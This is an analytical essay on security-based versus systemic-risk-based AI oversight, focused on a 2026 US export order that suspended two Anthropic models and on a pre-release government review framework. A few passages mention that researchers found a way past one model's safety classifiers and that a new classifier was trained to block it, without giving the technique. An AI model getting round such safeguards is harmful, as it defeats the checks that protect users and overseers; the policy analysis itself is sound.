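# Trade-offs between security-based and systemic-risk-based AI oversight

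## Two kinds of AI oversight and the costs at issue

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Security-based oversight treats a powerful AI model as something an adversary might acquire or an attacker might use, so officials control who may have the model and when. Security or export agencies usually run it. Systemic-risk-based oversight requires the companies that develop the most capable or most widely used models to work out what large-scale harm their models could do, and to reduce it.

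Critics often complain that the security approach may keep researchers from tools and subjects they need, sideline commercial use, and send business to foreign competitors. Systemic-risk rules appear to avoid these problems because, in principle, the developer rather than a government agency judges when a model is ready. But the comparison depends on how its terms are defined, and "systemic risk" means quite different things to a central banker, a European regulator and an AI scientist.

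### Models, weights and exports

Both kinds of oversight aim mainly at frontier models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because competitors have released better ones.

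Developers build such a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, which are called weights. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This measure is useful to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do, and the European Union (EU) currently sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP. However, training compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it is probably becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that recent improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more computing power when people use them.

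Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to Bengio and colleagues, these open-weight models bring large benefits to research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. But nobody can recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. An order to withdraw a model is therefore useful only while nobody but the developer has a copy.

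Export controls require a government licence before a listed item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls, which also cover deemed exports. Its *Deemed exports* guidance defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* guidance for its researchers explains that nothing has to leave the country. If source code is on the control list, an engineer on a work visa may need a licence to read it in California, while a colleague with permanent residence or naturalised citizenship does not. A similar rule applies abroad when a foreign company that receives the technology employs someone from a third country.

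### Four questions

The two kinds of oversight differ in what harm the government fears, who decides, what triggers the rule, and what the authority may do once the rule applies.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is a clear security case on the first three. The harm is cyberattack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall under the order, based on their results on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this official heads an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. Another law firm, Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the secret test with the EU's published criteria. Secrecy makes sense because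 attackers could learn from a public test which skills worry the government, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check whether officials drew the line in the right place.

The remedy is mild on paper, but its practical effect is harder to determine. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and officials help to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, meaning a regime that forbids an activity until the government permits it. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw two models made by the company Anthropic from public use. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, regards the order and the export controls together as licensing in practice.

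All four answers are different under the EU's AI Act. The harms range from damage to public health to violations of fundamental rights. The developer makes the first judgement and the European Commission supervises it. A model comes under oversight if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, a public criterion for which training compute is used as a stand-in. The first duties then fall on the developer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as testing the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model physically and digitally secure. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers even choose how much risk they will accept, but they have to set the level in advance so that they cannot relax it as a release date approaches.

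Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act thereby leaves private companies to decide much of what counts as systemic risk. The objection seems right. In this trade-off, officials give up some discretion over who gets a model, and companies gain discretion over how much danger is tolerable.

Rules also differ in legal force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Comparing an American export order with a typical provision from that sample would mostly mean comparing a legal requirement with advice, so it would be unsurprising to find that the advice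 cost less.

### The same harms on both lists

It would be convenient if security agencies worried about weapons and systemic-risk regulators worried about everything else. They do not divide the work that way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
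- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The White House order addresses cyberattack, and biological weapons are a classic security concern. *Recital 110* of the Act, an explanatory passage that accompanies the binding text, mentions public and economic security among the interests at stake. The Commission's code also includes security planning within a systemic-risk regime. It defines the outside attackers who might try to penetrate a developer's defences as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

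The two kinds of oversight differ mostly in method. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A security agency will want to see it early, keep it from adversaries, and perhaps let the defenders of banks and power grids use it first. A systemic-risk regulator will want the developer to show how it measured the danger, what it did to reduce it, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Both may delay the release, but they differ in who has to justify the delay and whether anyone outside the government can see the reasons.

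### Three meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a board to watch over the financial system after the 2008 crisis, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. Typically, one institution fails, its creditors cannot pay, and the trouble spreads to previously sound institutions. The board's main tools are warnings and recommendations.

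Under the AI Act, a systemic risk does not have to cascade in this way. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses and people who use products built on it. According to Carey, financial systemic risk arises inside a tightly connected system, while much of the AI risk arises from how a model interacts with the society around it. Economists can also study past financial crises, but most of the AI harms on the EU's list have not yet happened on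 the scale that the law anticipates.

Bengio and colleagues use a third meaning in their safety report, where systemic risks are those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The two they discuss are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own informed choices. They class cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. All four risks that the EU's code singles out therefore fall outside their definition of systemic risk, and they acknowledge this mismatch of terms in a footnote. American state law uses another term, catastrophic risk, for mass casualties or very large damage, and Schwab and colleagues note that it has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

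The claim that oversight limited to systemic risks would leave commerce alone is most plausible under the EU's definition of systemic risk. A regulator using that definition would look at a small number of developers, and most businesses that merely use AI would hardly notice. Under the financial definition, a regulator would look for dangerous dependence, such as thousands of firms relying on one model. Under the safety report's definition, widespread commercial use is itself the source of the risk, and it is difficult to see how a rule against such use could leave ordinary business untouched.

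### How three governments frame AI

Governments use both approaches at once. Guo and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence for this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which compares official AI policy texts from the United States, the EU and China from 2023 to 2025. They start from securitisation theory, which holds that security is a status rather than an objective condition, and that political actors confer it on an issue by presenting the issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. They then examine what happens once ordinary bureaucracies become responsible for dealing with the threat.

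Their method was to slide a 15-word window through the texts and record which terms share a window more often than chance would predict. The score they used, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p(x) is the share of windows containing the term x and p(x, y) the share containing both terms. Zero means that the two are unrelated, and one means that they always appear together.

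In the EU texts, "safety" is closest to "health" (similarity 0.517), followed by "security" (0.319). The central procedures concern certification, as for a medical device. In the American texts, "safety" is closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), and further from "security" (0.154). Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the words closest to it include those for stability, testing, grading and official filing.

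Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same vocabulary to govern different things. They did not test whether security-based and systemic-risk-based oversight coexist, but their results are consistent with it, because each power's texts use words about threats close to words about routine administrative duties. Some of this evidence is thin. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 windows of the American texts. If each window is 15 words long and moves one word at a time, a single use of a word produces 15 windows, so the strongest American association may rest on one sentence. The American texts also include the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since repealed, and policy texts do not show what officials do in practice. The laws themselves are more direct evidence that the two kinds of oversight coexist. The United States now has both a classified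 federal test for hacking ability and a Californian statute on catastrophic risk, and the EU has written public security into its definition of systemic risk.

### What would count as evidence of a cost

*Restricted research*, the simplest of the three costs to describe, would show up as abandoned projects, outside researchers losing access to a model, laboratories leaving foreign colleagues out of teams, and eventually papers that never appeared. A licence requirement alone proves little, since most university research involves no deemed exports, as Stony Brook University advises its staff. Evidence of this cost would have to show a fall in work on the controlled subject compared with similar work that the rule does not cover.

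*Crowding out* means that security purposes displace commercial ones because a government or developer diverts access, staff, computing power or sales. Security use alone does not prove displacement, since no customer is worse off if a company lends an agency computing capacity that would have stood idle. Data on waiting times, staff hours, prices and cancelled orders would help show whether displacement occurred. Security policy can also expand access. Under the White House order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate, and some of these users might otherwise have gone without them.

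*Weaker competitiveness* would appear as domestic firms losing customers, investment or market share to foreign rivals in the controlled products. This cost is the easiest to interpret in a self-serving way, because companies lose market share for many reasons and have a motive to blame regulation. Buyers' records of why they changed supplier are better evidence than sellers' complaints. All three tests apply equally to systemic-risk rules, since time that engineers spend on compliance documents delays a product just as waiting for a licence does.

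Comparing figures from before and after a rule is not enough to measure any of these, because governments usually impose controls after an alarming event, which has effects of its own. The June 2026 order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. That news would have changed what security researchers studied and what customers bought even if the White House had done nothing. Firms may also adjust before a rule arrives, so the "before" figures may already include some of the rule's effects.

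A better design adds a comparison group. If T is the output of the field under control and C that of a similar field without controls, the estimated effect is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before).

If papers on a controlled subject rise from 100 to 120 a year while papers on a neighbouring subject rise from 100 to 150, a simple before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 20 for the controlled subject. Comparing it with its neighbour shows a loss of 30, on the assumption that the two would have grown equally fast without the rule. This estimate is reliable only if the two fields were following similar trends beforehand and scientists did not move from one to the other in response to the rule. Each such move would be counted twice, as a loss for the controlled field and a gain for the comparison group.

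Almost no such comparisons exist yet for the American interventions of 2026, because the measures are only months old and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Older controls on pathogens, satellites and encryption have been in place long enough to provide evidence.

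## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and within hours no customer of any nationality could use them. The episode lasted 18 days and is the clearest American example of security-based oversight of an AI model already on sale. It was too short to show up much in publication counts or market shares, but it produced letters, testimony, court filings and company statements that show in unusual detail how a control designed for foreign adversaries affected ordinary American customers.

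### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to requests that look dangerous. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that the American and British governments both reviewed Fable before its release.

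At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

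On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority, and on 23 June a customer sued. Lutnick relented in two steps. A second letter, on 26 June, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. A third, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

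### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models by location and by nationality. Anthropic could have roughly enforced the location restriction by blocking connections from abroad, but that would not have enforced the nationality restriction. Because the letter covered deemed exports, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, even if she connected from an American address and paid with an American card. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it would have had to ask every business customer to sort its own staff.

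The letter also took effect immediately. Anthropic risked heavy penalties under export law for every foreign person who used the models after that Friday evening, but it broke no export rule by cutting off Americans. The only safe course was to shut down the models completely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the result as a global kill switch, although the letter's wording did not require one.

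The short notice therefore contributed as much to the shutdown as the order's breadth did. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks and kept serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls based on users' nationality. Such checks would be less drastic than a shutdown, but they would be a permanent burden and would still exclude the engineer in Seattle.

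### The government's reasons and its terms

Lutnick did not explain his concern in the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The public knows the government's case mostly from people who spoke for it afterwards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks described the flaw as grave and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

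Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It tested less capable models already on the market and found that they could match everything in the Amazon report. It also argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow flaws, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard stops every attempt to get around it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the order had resulted from a telephone call by Amazon's chief executive. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards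 can still have a serious flaw, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers seem to have been less alarmed than the officials who acted.

Lutnick based the withdrawal of the licence requirement on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach adversaries, and on several promises from Anthropic. The company promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to work alongside official testers, dedicated research teams and "a significant compute allocation".

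Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Fable's return and fallout* describes complaints from some users that Fable performed worse after it came back. The new classifier may partly explain these complaints, although nobody has established the cause.

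### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many observers doubted that the June order was only about software flaws, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month vetting for a top-secret clearance and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

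On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, as the court later observed. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

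Two courts have since reached opposite results on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems by two votes to one. The rulings are compatible because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The appeals judges considered only the one under a 2018 law on procurement security and found "ample support" for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

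Neither court ruled on the June order, which came from a different department under a different statute. The evidence that the order was retaliation is circumstantial. Officials singled out one company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that they had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. Judge Lin's later finding also shows that some leaders in the same administration had been willing to use security powers to punish the company.

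There is also evidence that the order was not meant to harm Anthropic. Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, raised the alarm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told the news site Axios the administration had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, so the worry about hacking was not confined to one firm. The administration also let Anthropic back into the market within three weeks, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to harm the company.

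A genuine security concern probably started the affair. Hostility may help explain why officials responded with a worldwide ban on a Friday evening, but nobody has shown that it did. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes the sensible point that the process was bad in either case. If a government can withdraw a product without publishing its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted out of caution or revenge, and other companies have to plan for both.

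### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a single company that a certain transaction now needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, usually to stop dealings with particular buyers. Lutnick's letter was new in that it applied to every foreign person in the world.

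The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities might interest those services, but the firm could find no precedent for using the regulation to cover ordinary people in other countries as well.

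A more basic question is whether anything was exported. A Fable user sends a prompt to a server and receives text in reply, but the model's weights stay where they are. For a user abroad, Commerce would have to treat this exchange as sending the model out of the country. For a foreign user inside the United States, the deemed-export rule would require Commerce to show a "release" of technology or source code.

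But the bureau itself concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that remote access to software on a cloud server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws an analogy with object code, the version of a program that computers run. The regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. Congress also seems to have thought the law did not cover remote access, since in January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to it.

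Commerce has two plausible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough prompting can reproduce much of the model's capability, using the model starts to resemble acquiring it. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But distillation takes systematic querying on a large scale, and the letter covered even a single question from one user.

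Rozenshtein develops the other reply, which concerns the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building one, that answer might be an export. This seems the best argument for Commerce, because the answer actually crosses the border. However, Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and named no category of dangerous output.

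Commerce's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the public debate mostly ignored. Some of them can handle the weights directly, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. Harvard Law Review points to an exemption for software that is already widely available, which poses a further difficulty for the claim about customers. If every reply from Fable released the model, Anthropic had released it to a very large public, which begins to look like publication. Commerce could answer that customers accept terms restricting what they do with it, but it would then be defending a rather strained account of what customers receive.

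In their letter of 18 June, the four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none for the kind of letter the department had issued. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, so the bureau apparently needed less agreement within the government to withdraw a product from the world market than to approve a single sale.

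Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs people in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion dropped the case when access came back, so the court did not settle these claims. One of its lawyers warned in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

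The government still benefits from a power that no court has tested. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary review in the president's order of 2 June. A developer deciding whether to volunteer will presumably remember what happened with Fable, regardless of how a judge might have ruled on prompts.

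### The rule that Commerce had abandoned

Security-based oversight can work through published rules instead of private letters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers could tell from their own training records whether the rule applied to them, and they had about four months to prepare.

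That rule would not have affected most Fable customers, because it covered copies of the weights and not conversations with a model on an American server. A lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable to summarise documents, for example, never receives the weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". The complaint was partly justified, because the rule also capped exports of AI chips country by country, which is a much larger intervention in trade than requiring a licence for a few files. But rescinding the whole rule also removed the new control-list entry for model weights. When officials became worried about a particular model thirteen months later, they had no published standard to apply. Just Security suggests that without broader rules the department may have little choice but to issue one-off private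 directives. The earlier rule weakens the claim that security controls must disrupt commerce, since much of the disruption in June came from secrecy, immediate effect and the decision to control use as well as possession, and the rescinded rule had none of these features.

### Foreign-born staff and outside researchers

The order affected research, but the size of the effect is unknown. Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the company's newest models. Rozenshtein remarked that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos but, as Mayer Brown notes, did not address Fable. From 26 to 30 June, it therefore appears that foreign engineers at Anthropic could work on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable,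 the version with more.

Outside researchers lost access to Fable regardless of nationality. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. So many signatures are good evidence that specialists saw a downside to the ban, but they don't show how many projects stopped or how many people continued their work with another model until July.

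Rozenshtein also expects lasting harm if such controls continue, because American laboratories depend on foreign talent and would find it harder to recruit. This forecast is reasonable, but testing it would require records of job applications, refusals and departures over a period much longer than 18 days.

### Customers and cyber defenders

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and all of them lost access to it. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models remained available and Fable had been on the market for only three days. Kohli, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026), wrote that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that vanished overnight, but few businesses rebuild their workflows in three days. Legion's claim that its existence was at stake deserves similar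 caution, particularly since it appeared in a lawsuit and no court tested it. The same order would have done far more damage if the model had been in use for a year.

The interruption probably mattered more to cyber defenders, because Mythos could do things that the older models could not. Anthropic says it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's Glasswing partners lost access to it for two weeks. On 26 June the government restored access for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to widen access for other partners in the US and abroad. Critics argued that the order weakened the defences it was supposed to protect. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who called the order an "own goal". She may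 well be right, but the loss is hard to measure without knowing which flaws the defenders would have found in those two weeks and whether attackers found any of them first.

Crowding out is visible in two places. The government restored access for approved infrastructure operators on 26 June, while ordinary customers waited until July. This reflected priority rather than scarce capacity, since serving one group did not prevent Anthropic from serving the other. The company's promises of staff and computing power are closer to real displacement, because an engineer who assists government testers is not improving the product that week. But Anthropic gave no figures, and it would have spent some of this effort anyway. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams to double the number working on Fable's safeguards without being ordered to.

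### Allies and foreign competitors

The strongest reactions abroad were about dependence. Kohli argued that India now needed sovereign AI, meaning models that a country controls itself, because a decision in Washington could cut Indian firms off from tools they rely on. The order's wording made no exception for allies, and it seems to have covered even the British government's testers, who had helped examine Fable before its release.

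The French legal scholar Théodore Christakis drew a different lesson from others in allied countries. He wrote in *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) that the order might reflect a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate kill switch against them. He is surely right about intent, but a buyer abroad may not care much about that if the service stops either way.

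William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that strict controls push buyers towards alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. The substitutes may be worse at first, but their sales help to pay for better ones. His earlier examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly expected that American limits on frontier models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. Reinsch also warns that loose controls let dangerous technology leak to capable rivals.

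These are predictions, and the evidence so far consists mostly of calls for domestic AI. A government that already wanted a national model had every reason to cite Fable in support of it. Signed contracts or budgets would be better evidence. The order may also have persuaded some buyers only to keep a second supplier, which could just as easily be another American company.

### Chinese models in American companies

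The spread of Chinese open-weight models inside the United States looks like the strongest evidence of lost business. A letter from the Commerce Department cannot switch off a downloaded model, so the June order gave American firms a new reason to prefer one. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation into the use of the Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

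Adoption of Chinese models is extensive. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so most of this use would not appear in sales figures.

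The timing makes it hard to attribute the trend to the order. The committees opened their investigation in April, two months before Lutnick's letter, because they already believed that American firms were becoming dependent on Chinese models. They attribute the adoption to low cost, easy customisation, performance close to the frontier, and the lack of an American open-weight model that competes on price and quality. The uses fit that explanation. Airbnb, for example, wanted a cheap model that it could modify and run on its own terms for millions of routine tasks. Fable was an expensive closed model that Airbnb could not have downloaded even without the order.

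The chairs are not neutral, since they want public support for American open models and, as Republicans, had little incentive to blame a Republican administration. But their main explanation also draws on documents and internal evaluations they examined from the companies that made the choices.

The order could still have sped up a trend it did not start. Monthly records might show whether firms that had relied on Anthropic moved towards downloadable models faster than other firms after 12 June. But Chinese developers also released new models over the summer, and better free models would have drawn customers from Anthropic even without the order. One of those models, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is also relevant to the security argument. According to the committees, an American developer had found by September that it could build complete cyber exploits about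 as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

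## Government review of AI models before release in the United States

The export order of 12 June took a model away from people who were already using it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, addresses the same concern at an earlier stage by letting security officials examine a model before anyone outside the company gets it. This should be less disruptive than a recall because nobody has yet built anything on the model. How disruptive it is depends on how long officials take and whom they give access to first, and the executive order doesn't specify either.

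### From benchmark to release

One section of the White House order concerns the release of models. It sets out four steps:

1. A group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), builds a classified benchmark, which is a set of tests of how good a model is at hacking, and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
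3. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the public has to wait longer, although commentators often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves. In theory a covered model might never reach the public, though that seems unlikely because a company that has spent heavily on training a model wants customers for it.

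The section ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials and industry had fought over this. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. Twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the clause rules out that kind of mandatory approval.

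The export order against Anthropic went against the spirit of this clause, but probably not its wording. The Center for American Progress calls the order a stark contradiction of the clause, but the clause restricts only its own section, and another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. The clause therefore did not protect developers from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

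The government was also testing models long before June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, and the centre reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The order added a formal designation with consequences. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre, a week after the signing, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. If so, outside researchers lost one of the few government sources on what new models can do, though this is a small loss compared with losing the models themselves.

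### A finished framework that remains secret

Officials had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large AI companies had read the framework by September, but that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published.

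The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security as defendants. The government responded quickly with 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

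The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether a developer in the programme may still share its models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to the British testers who helped examine Fable.

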